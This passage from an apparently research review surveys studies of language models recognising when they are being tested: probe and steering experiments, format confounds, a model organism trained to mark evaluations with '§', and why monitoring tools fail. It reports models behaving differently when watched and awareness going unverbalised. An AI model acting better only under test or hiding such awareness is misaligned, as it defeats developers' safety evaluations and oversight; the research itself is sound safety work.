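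That comparison isn't very informative about self-knowledge. The people answered only 20 of these questions, and most of the people had probably never seen fine-tuning data, whereas language models' training data includes a lot of text about how developers train such models. The benchmark's overall score for situational awareness is even less specific, because it averages Stage Judgement with tests of causal reasoning, recognizing misuse and planning how to stack blocks.

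### Comparing activations with answers

A model's answers may not reveal everything its activations contain. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared the two in 11 models from three families. Manek first recorded each model's activations on 203 pairs of prompts, one labeled as evaluation and one as deployment. The average difference between them gave a direction in each layer that could serve as a linear probe. Manek then applied the probes to 400 new questions, half from each category, and separately asked the models to classify the same questions. Guessing would get half the answers right. These are six of the models:

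| Model | Best probe (AUC) | Accuracy when asked | Position of best layer (0% = start, 100% = end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% | 38% |

Neither measure rises steadily with model size. The Llama model has the strongest probe signal of the 11 models, but its answers are no better than chance, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. The smallest Gemma model is the most accurate when asked, and the largest is barely better than chance.

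The gap between probes and answers is probably smaller than the table suggests. A model that rated every test as more test-like than every ordinary prompt would distinguish them perfectly, but its accuracy would be 50% if it always answered "evaluation". Manek also reports only the best layer for each model, chosen on the same 400 questions, which inflates the probes' scores.

In the Qwen and Gemma families, the best layer for probing tends to be near the end in smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek suggests this may be because larger models represent evaluation more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. But a signal that a probe can read in the first few layers could just as well be something superficial, such as formatting.

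### Why a probe's signal doesn't show that the model uses it

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that formatting can badly mislead a probe. Devbunova trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, then had another model rewrite user messages as multiple-choice questions or math problems. The probe labeled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation, but none of the test items written in a conversational style.

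When Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds of text, it mislabeled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognized every conversational test item. However, the probe might have learned to recognize the sources of the text rather than what distinguishes a test, because the conversational items all came from one dataset and the rewritten messages all came from one model.

Models' answers are vulnerable to the same problem. Nayan and colleagues gave 32 models Devbunova's four kinds of text, and the highest AUC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, which is about chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks at the reasons models give for their judgments. In models with under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking input. At around 12 billion, that share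 fell to about 60%, while roughly 35% of the reasons involved remembered benchmarks or reasoning about the situation. The reasons a model gives aren't always what determined its answer, but the trend is plausible.

Even if a probe has found the right information, the model may not use it, just as quantized models don't use the clear traces of their own precision. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a layer in each of six open models where a probe separated tests from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.7. They gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had another model rate how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed none. The correlation between probe scores and ratings never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction correlated with the ratings about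 as well as the probe did. But with so few positive ratings, even a very good probe could not have produced a high correlation.

To find out whether a signal affects behavior, researchers have to change the signal. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models toward the evaluation side of the probe's direction, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Nayan and colleagues used similar steering on Llama 3.1 8B, which raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had no such effect. These experiments are much better evidence than a probe's accuracy, and they show that the models can respond to the signal. But steering can push activations further than any real prompt would, so it remains unclear how much the signal matters in normal use.

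### Whether recognizing a test changes behavior

Developers rely on safety tests when deciding whether to release a model. If a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, it will look safer than it is. Accurate self-knowledge could make this problem worse, since a model that knows who made it and how it was trained has a better idea of what its developer is testing for. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic result in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse in test scenarios when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

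A more direct experiment is to tell models that they are in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that a note to this effect reduced bias in nearly all the models tested, on a task that measures how much a model's own values influence its answers. Nayan and colleagues added different sentences to 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 open models complied:

| Added to the request | Average compliance |
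|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| A claim that the situation is real | 12.2% |
| A claim that a grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

On average, these models complied less often when told that the situation was real, whereas a model that behaved well only when tested should comply more often. Perhaps any serious-sounding sentence makes them more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B also became safer when steered toward "deployment" and more harmful when steered toward "evaluation", which is the reverse of what the safety concern predicts. These are small models, and Sonnet 4.5's behavior is a better guide to what more capable ones might do. Still, the results show that recognizing a test has no fixed effect on behavior.

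A model might even misbehave because it recognizes a test, if it treats the scenario as fiction without real consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want, contributes to evaluation awareness and therefore to apparent misalignment. So if a model behaves differently when tested, that is not enough to show that it is acting strategically.

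Developers usually look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and that Claude Mythos 5's awareness was significant but not always verbalized. Counting only unprompted mentions can mislead developers into thinking that evaluation awareness is disappearing when models are identifying more evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

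### Benefits of accurate self-knowledge

Self-knowledge would also help developers and users. A developer could ask a fine-tuned model what it had learned, including any side effects, and get an honest report. But introspection adapters produce some false descriptions, and the models that Vaugrante and colleagues had partly repaired rated themselves safer than they were. For now, such reports can suggest what to check, but a reassuring report is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

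A model might also detect tampering, such as a hosting company's undisclosed use of a cheaper quantized copy. Models can name their number format if specially trained to, but without special training they detect injected concepts only some of the time and may confuse them with odd prompts. Anyone who has the original weights can compare the two copies directly, which is far more reliable. Self-reports would mainly help users who can only chat with the model, and those users would have to trust that whoever altered it hadn't also trained it to deny the change.

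A model's knowledge of its own limits is probably the most immediately useful kind of self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* tests this with 453 very difficult questions. The model answers each question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it thinks it can solve that question. It gets credit for saying yes to questions it answers correctly and no to those it gets wrong. This scoring rewards modesty as much as self-knowledge. A model that answered 30% of the questions correctly and said no every time would score 70% without knowing which ones it could answer.

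The benchmark's largest gap between people and models is in self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring group of people scored 50.6% higher than the median model. Part of this gap is assumed, because the researchers gave every person a score of 100% on the task of recognizing one's own writing after a pilot with three participants.

Li and colleagues advise against training models specifically for self-awareness because the effects are unknown. That caution is reasonable, but the benefits and risks of self-awareness don't always depend on the same knowledge. A model can recognize a test from documents and cues alone, but it needs information from inside itself to report an undisclosed change to its weights. Training a model in one of these abilities may not improve the other much, and overall scores on a test of situational awareness were slightly lower after Geiping's routing training.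 The abilities still overlap, because a model that could describe its training in detail would also know more about what its developer wanted to see.

### Responses to knowledge from documents

A developer can strongly influence what a model learns from documents by changing its training data. Donnelly and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol "§" to a response whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. After further training on examples, Qwen did this itself. With no system prompt, it added the symbol to 91% of its answers on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and to 8% of its responses to real users' messages.

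Developers could similarly remove descriptions of safety tests from training data. But filters miss copies, as the old Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's data show, and a model with web access can look up what the filter removed. Filtering also leaves the model knowing less about AI testing, which makes it less useful to people who do that work and less able to answer questions about how its developer tested it. Even with filtering, a model can still recognize some tests from the prompt alone.

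### Responses to inference from cues

If a model recognizes tests from cues in the prompt, evaluators can try to remove the cues. They can base tests on real conversations, avoid exam-like formatting, and write many different scenarios. The set that Haiku 4.5 recognized instead had many versions of a few scenarios. Evaluators can also measure how recognizable a test is before relying on it. Many current tests would be easy to recognize. On a subset of the benchmarks in *EvalDetectBench*, three frontier models answered "evaluation" more than 83% of the time on average.

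Removing every cue is hard. In the same study, replacing up to nine messages at the end of real conversations with messages written by a different model did not eliminate the original writer's influence on the scores. Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether a model was under oversight, and even neutral paraphrases made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. But a probe trained on the original wording separated the reworded questions almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.98), so whatever cues the probe used had survived the rewording.

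Some cues are also necessary to the test, so more realistic wording can't remove them. For example, a test of whether a model would misuse an opportunity to do serious harm has to offer one, and such opportunities are rare in ordinary use.

### Responses to internal access

Filtering training data and making prompts realistic would not affect what a model learns from its own activations. For example, evaluators sometimes steer a model during a test to make it behave as if it were in deployment. The steering vector is the same kind of disturbance that some models detect in concept injection experiments, so a model might notice it even if nothing in the prompt was suspicious. Researchers can look for this kind of knowledge only by studying the model itself.

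The available tools can't yet reliably predict from a model's activations whether it will signal that it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues used the "§" symbol as a label for when their model recognized a test, and tried to predict it from activations recorded before the symbol appeared. They tried ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words, and Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently beat chance. The researchers had built all these tools on the original Qwen model, and fine-tuning may have changed the activations in ways that made the tools fail. A developer that monitors a new version of a model with tools built for the old one would face the same problem.

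Sahoo and colleagues argue that RLHF penalizes what a model expresses, so training a model not to mention evaluations could leave its ability to recognize them intact. Developers would then lose one of the few signs of evaluation awareness they can currently observe. The loss would be greater for outside evaluators, who have little other evidence without access to a closed model's activations.
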